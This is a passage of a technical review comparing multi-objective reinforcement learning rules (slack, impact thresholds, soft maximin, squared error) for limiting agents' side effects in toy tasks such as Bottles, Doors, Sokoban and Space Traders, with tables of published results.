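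The method can also sacrifice a lot of task performance for a small reduction in side effects. If half the slack is enough to remove nearly all the damage, the agent still uses the other half to remove the rest. Because the method puts the task first, Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend it only for side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous.

In *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination*, Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues extend slack to teams. In one test, a robot pushing its box alone does no harm, but neighbouring robots make a loud noise if they push at the same time. Each robot rules out actions that would set back its own task too much, and neighbours then choose jointly from the remaining actions. This reduced side effects more than having each robot learn separately.

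### Smooth functions

Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, replace the threshold with a curve. Their main rule applies the same function to each objective and adds the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0

f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Each additional unit of loss counts for more than the last, while each additional unit of gain counts for less. With breakable bottles, carrying one at a time scores ln 37 = 3.61. Carrying two scores ln 42.56 = 3.75 for the task and 1 − e^0.271 = −0.31 for impact, a total of 3.44, so the agent carries one. With unbreakable bottles, carrying two scores 3.80 and carrying one scores 3.61, so the agent carries two.

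The logarithm keeps the agent responding to large gains. If the function used 1 − e^(−x) throughout, task returns of 36 and 42 would both score almost exactly 1. In a separate task about gathering food, drink and gold, agents with the logarithm spent about 258 of their last 5,000 steps collecting gold when it was most valuable, compared with 40 for agents with an older, purely exponential rule.

Smith and colleagues also tried a squared-error rule, which subtracts the square of the impact value from the task value. The table shows what the agent would choose under each rule if it knew the true averages.

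| Rule | Breakable | Unbreakable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Two | Two |
| Weighted sum, impact weight of 50 | One | Two |
| Impact threshold of −0.1, then task | One | Two |
| Task threshold of 30, then impact | One | Tie |
| Both thresholds, then task | One | Two |
| Task first, with 15 per cent slack | One | Two |
| Smooth function | One | Two |
| Squared error | Two | Two |

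### The 2022 experiments

Smith and colleagues compared the rules on both Bottles tasks, Doors and Sokoban. They trained each agent for 5,000 episodes, ran it for 100 more without learning, and repeated the whole process 100 times. The table gives average hidden scores during and after learning.

| Task | Smooth | Impact threshold | Weighted sum | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakable bottles | 6.54, then 36.00 | 1.81, then 36.00 | 1.48, then 27.42 | 1.43, then 25.90 |
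| Unbreakable bottles | 27.99, then 43.64 | 27.09, then 43.63 | 28.76, then 43.70 | 28.71, then 43.70 |
| Doors | 4.38, then 43.00 | 3.87, then 43.00 | −0.47, then 25.00 | −0.48, then 25.00 |
| Sokoban | −10.29, then 4.36 | 10.76, then 40.00 | −14.97, then −4.00 | −14.98, then −4.00 |

In three tasks, agents learned faster with the smooth rule than with the threshold rule, though the advantage was large only with breakable bottles. Their final behaviour was practically the same under both rules. The threshold rule did far better in Sokoban.

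Smith and colleagues then multiplied one of the two rewards by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. They had expected the smooth rule to handle a change in the scale of impact better. The next table gives scores during learning, with the smooth rule first and the threshold rule second.

| Impact multiplied by | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breakable bottles | 1.38, 1.46 | 1.88, 1.41 | 6.54, 1.81 | 4.44, −0.22 | −3.49, −0.48 |
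| Unbreakable bottles | 28.73, 28.79 | 28.74, 28.72 | 27.99, 27.09 | 25.90, 23.37 | 18.67, 14.60 |
| Doors | −0.58, −0.49 | 8.29, −0.63 | 4.38, 3.87 | 3.74, 3.63 | 2.73, 2.82 |
| Sokoban | −14.97, −14.97 | −14.98, −14.95 | −10.29, 10.76 | 10.92, 10.72 | 3.76, 10.49 |

The smooth rule was significantly better in six of the 16 rescaled settings and worse in two. Its clearest success was in Doors with impact scaled to a tenth of its usual size, where its agents learned to close the doors and the threshold agents didn't. But the experimenters didn't rescale the threshold, which a designer who rescales impact can also do.

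Rescaling the task reward made almost no difference to the threshold rule, which only ranks task returns after checking impact. The smooth rule was much less stable in Sokoban. It scored 10.86 during learning when the task reward was a hundredth of its usual size, and about −11 when the reward was 10 or 100 times its usual size.

### Why the smooth rule failed in Sokoban

Smith and colleagues suggest that getting impact right before pursuing the task may be especially important in Sokoban. The scores imply that the quick route has a task return of 46 and an impact of −1, and that the careful route has 40 and 0. The smooth rule gives the quick route 3.85 − 1.72 = 2.13 and the careful route 3.71, so an agent that knew both would take the careful one. But the final average of 4.36 is exactly what 19 careful agents and 81 careless ones would produce, so the more specific cause may be that most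 agents did not know both routes.

The careless agents probably never learned the careful route's value. If Q-values start at zero, the quick route's score of 2.13 ranks it above anything untried, so an agent that finds it early tends to keep taking it. The rescaled results fit this explanation. For the smooth, squared-error and weighted-sum rules, most agents ended up on the careful route only when the quick route's score was close to zero or below. With the task reward at a tenth of its usual size, the smooth rule gave the quick route a score of 0.005, and 83 of the 100 agents learned the careful route.

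The threshold rule avoids this problem because the quick route's impact of −1 fails the threshold, while an untried action with an estimate of zero passes. For the smooth rule, higher starting Q-values for the task might help by making untried actions look more attractive.

### Squaring the impact

Smith and colleagues blame the squared-error rule's poor results on positive impact rewards, such as the +1 for closing a door, because squaring turns these rewards into penalties. They say the rule is better suited to a count of current violations than to the change in that count.

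Scale must also have contributed. The square of −1 is 1, so for one open door or one displaced box the rule gives the same score as a weighted sum with equal weights. This would explain why the two rules performed almost identically. Squaring also shrinks an average impact of −0.27 to a penalty of 0.07, so under this rule the agent carries two breakable bottles, although broken bottles never produce a positive reward.

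When Smith and colleagues multiplied impact by 10, squared-error agents learned good behaviour in all four tasks. In Doors they scored 43, which is the score for closing the doors. If positive rewards had been the main problem there, making them ten times larger should have made it worse. A designer using the rule can avoid positive values by adding the current potential to the impact Q-values, as is done for a threshold, and should then choose the scale carefully.

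### An agent that stops acting

A threshold on impact can leave an agent unable to finish its task. Suppose an agent with a threshold of −0.1 picks up two breakable bottles while exploring. It can't put a bottle down, and every way of reaching the destination now carries a 27 per cent risk, which is more than the threshold allows. Staying at the source has no impact, so the agent stays there and loses a point at every step, because the task return can never outweigh the threshold.

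The trained agent avoids this trap by never picking up the second bottle, but during training, random moves keep putting the agent back in the trap. In some of Smith and colleagues' runs, the threshold agents' task score stopped improving around episode 2,000 and caught up with that of the smooth-rule agents only around episode 4,000. The smooth rule gives moving on with both bottles a score of about 3.5, and standing still becomes less attractive with every lost point.

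To test whether this gradual response caused the faster learning, Smith and colleagues rounded the Q-values before applying the smooth function. With breakable bottles, rounding impact to the nearest whole number lowered the score during learning from about 6.5 to 4.08, and rounding to the nearest hundred lowered it to 1.39, below the threshold rule's score. This supports their explanation, but rounding also removes information about risk, since −0.27 becomes 0.

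With many objectives, an agent might find that every useful action harms at least one of them. Smith and colleagues propose that the agent ask a person for help when its rule forbids the action that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives and it has no other usable plan. Where some damage is tolerable, the agent can avoid this problem by putting the task first and allowing a limited loss of task reward, because standing still forever would usually exceed that limit.

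### Noisy values near a threshold

So far, the agent's Q-values have been the true averages. In practice, they change with every new experience, and a small error can put an action on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose each trip with two breakable bottles moves the impact estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest outcome. Starting from the true value of −0.27, ten trips in a row without a drop raise the estimate above −0.1, and the agent would then treat two bottles as safe. The chance of no drops in any given ten trips is about 4 per cent.

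*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in Space Traders, a task in which a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back. On each leg it can fly directly, take a slower but safe indirect route, or teleport. The agent has to complete at least 88 per cent of its missions and, subject to that, take as little time as possible.

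| Outward | Return | Missions completed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | Indirect | 90% | 14.5 |
| Indirect | Direct | 90% | 19.9 |
| Indirect | Teleport | 85% | 12.0 |
| Direct | Direct | 81% | 12.6 |

The first policy is the right one. Ding and colleagues trained each type of agent 20 times, with a constant learning rate and with one that fell to zero, which lets the Q-values settle. The table shows how many runs ended with the right policy.

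| Method | Constant rate | Falling rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard multiobjective Q-learning | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a reward of −1 for each failed mission | 10 | 20 |
| Also using average results from other episodes | 15 | 20 |
| Choosing a whole policy before setting out | 14 | 20 |

The last method isolates the effect of noise. The agent only has to compare nine complete policies, yet it still chose wrongly in six of 20 runs until the learning rate fell. A few lucky missions sometimes made flying directly both ways appear to meet the threshold. This method is impractical for larger tasks because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The two methods above it are also unreliable, since each failed in every run on a slightly altered version of Space Traders.

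Noise can also make an agent too cautious. With impact multiplied by 10, Smith and colleagues' weighted-sum agents should have carried two breakable bottles, which scores about 38.9, compared with 36 for carrying one. Their hidden score after learning was 35.75, which means almost all of them carried one. A run of drops had probably pushed their estimate for two bottles below 36. The agents then stopped carrying two, so they never corrected the estimate.

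Even an error that affects every action equally can cause wrong choices under a threshold rule. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) took ten policies from a version of Deep Sea Treasure and added the same amount to all their Q-values. An agent using a weighted sum always chose correctly. With a threshold on time, the agent made many errors after small additions and got almost every choice wrong after large ones. In one example, a treasure that took 14 moves to reach exceeded the limit of 13, but adding 2.5 to its values made it the agent's first choice.

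A shaping potential shifts the values in the same way, but the designer knows the size of the shift and can reverse it. The slack rule doesn't need a correction for either shift, because it compares differences between Q-values in the same state.

### Average returns and single episodes

Letting the learning rate fall made the standard Space Traders agent learn the same wrong policy in all 20 runs, flying out to planet B indirectly and returning directly. At B, the agent always chooses to fly directly because this saves time and completes 90 per cent of the remaining journeys. It then has to fly out indirectly to keep the success rate for the whole mission above 88 per cent. It should instead fly directly to B and return by the safe, indirect route, because failures on the way out have already used up the allowance for failure. But an agent that has reached B bases its choice only on its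 own successful journey, not on the earlier failures.

This difficulty comes from applying the threshold to the average return. Applying a rule to each episode instead can lead to a different choice. Suppose a broken bottle has an impact of −5 under the squared-error rule. Carrying two bottles has an average impact of −1.36, which gives a penalty of 1.8 when squared, so carrying two scores 39.7 against 36 for the alternative. If the rule is applied to each episode, the penalty is 25 on 27.1 per cent of trips, or 6.8 on average, and the score for carrying two falls to 34.8, below the alternative.

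The average suits a company that makes thousands of deliveries and can budget for some breakage, but the per-episode criterion is better for a patient who will receive a treatment once or the owner of an irreplaceable vase.

Ordinary Q-values are averages, so they can't fully support the per-episode criterion. In an example from Vamplew and colleagues, the score is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal chance, and both outcomes score 9. Another always gives (8, −3, −3), which scores 7. The first action's average outcome, (7, −3, −3), scores only 5, so an agent that scores average outcomes takes the second action. In their experiments, all but one of the agents with learning rates up to 0.7 settled on the wrong action.

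The same error can occur even when nothing in the environment is random. If two later actions have the same score but different vectors, an agent that chooses between them at random learns a misleading average of their vectors. Always breaking ties the same way reduced this error but didn't eliminate it.

One solution is to learn the whole distribution of outcomes. Another, which Vamplew and colleagues take from Cai and colleagues (2023), uses the score as a potential. Each action's reward is then the change it makes in the score, much as in *AETDICE*. With this second solution, the agent no longer has the separate Q-values that can help explain its choices, and it still has to keep track of past rewards.

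### Rewards after deployment

An agent whose rule depends on past rewards still needs rewards after training, unless a learned model predicts them. Vamplew and Foale warn against training on real rewards and then switching to predicted ones.

They return to their example, in which the first reward is (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random and the score is the lower of the two totals, and add a safer first move that leads to a score of 3. An agent that sees its real rewards should still take the risky move, because it can always score 4. The model predicts the average, (2, 2), so an agent that switches from real rewards to the model's predictions no longer knows which second move to make and scores 2 on average. An agent that trained with the model would learn to take the safer move.

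A potential-based impact term removes part of this problem, because without discounting the agent can use the current state to calculate its actual past impact in this episode, rather than an average over possible outcomes. In the Farama Foundation's version of the Bottles tasks, for example, the agent can calculate the potential just from observing which squares have bottles on the ground.

Whether this is enough depends on the rule for choosing actions. A past total matters only if adding the same amount to every action's value could change which action is chosen.

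| Rule | Past impact needed? | Past task reward needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum | No | No |
| Impact threshold, then task | Yes | No |
| Task threshold, then impact | No | Yes |
| Thresholds on both | Yes | Yes |
| Task first, with slack | No | No |
| Smooth function on episode totals | Yes | Yes |

An agent that applies a threshold to impact and uses the task only to break ties can therefore work without any reward signal after training. An agent that uses a smooth rule still needs to know how much task reward it has accumulated. In the Bottles tasks, it can calculate this from the number of deliveries and a clock, but a robot whose task reward came from laboratory sensors would need those sensors or a model.

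The agent also has to be able to observe whatever the potential measures. If a vase breaks behind a closed door, a potential calculated from the robot's view of the room won't reflect the damage. A potential also doesn't help with thresholds on average returns, because the current state shows what happened in this episode but not how often other episodes went wrong.
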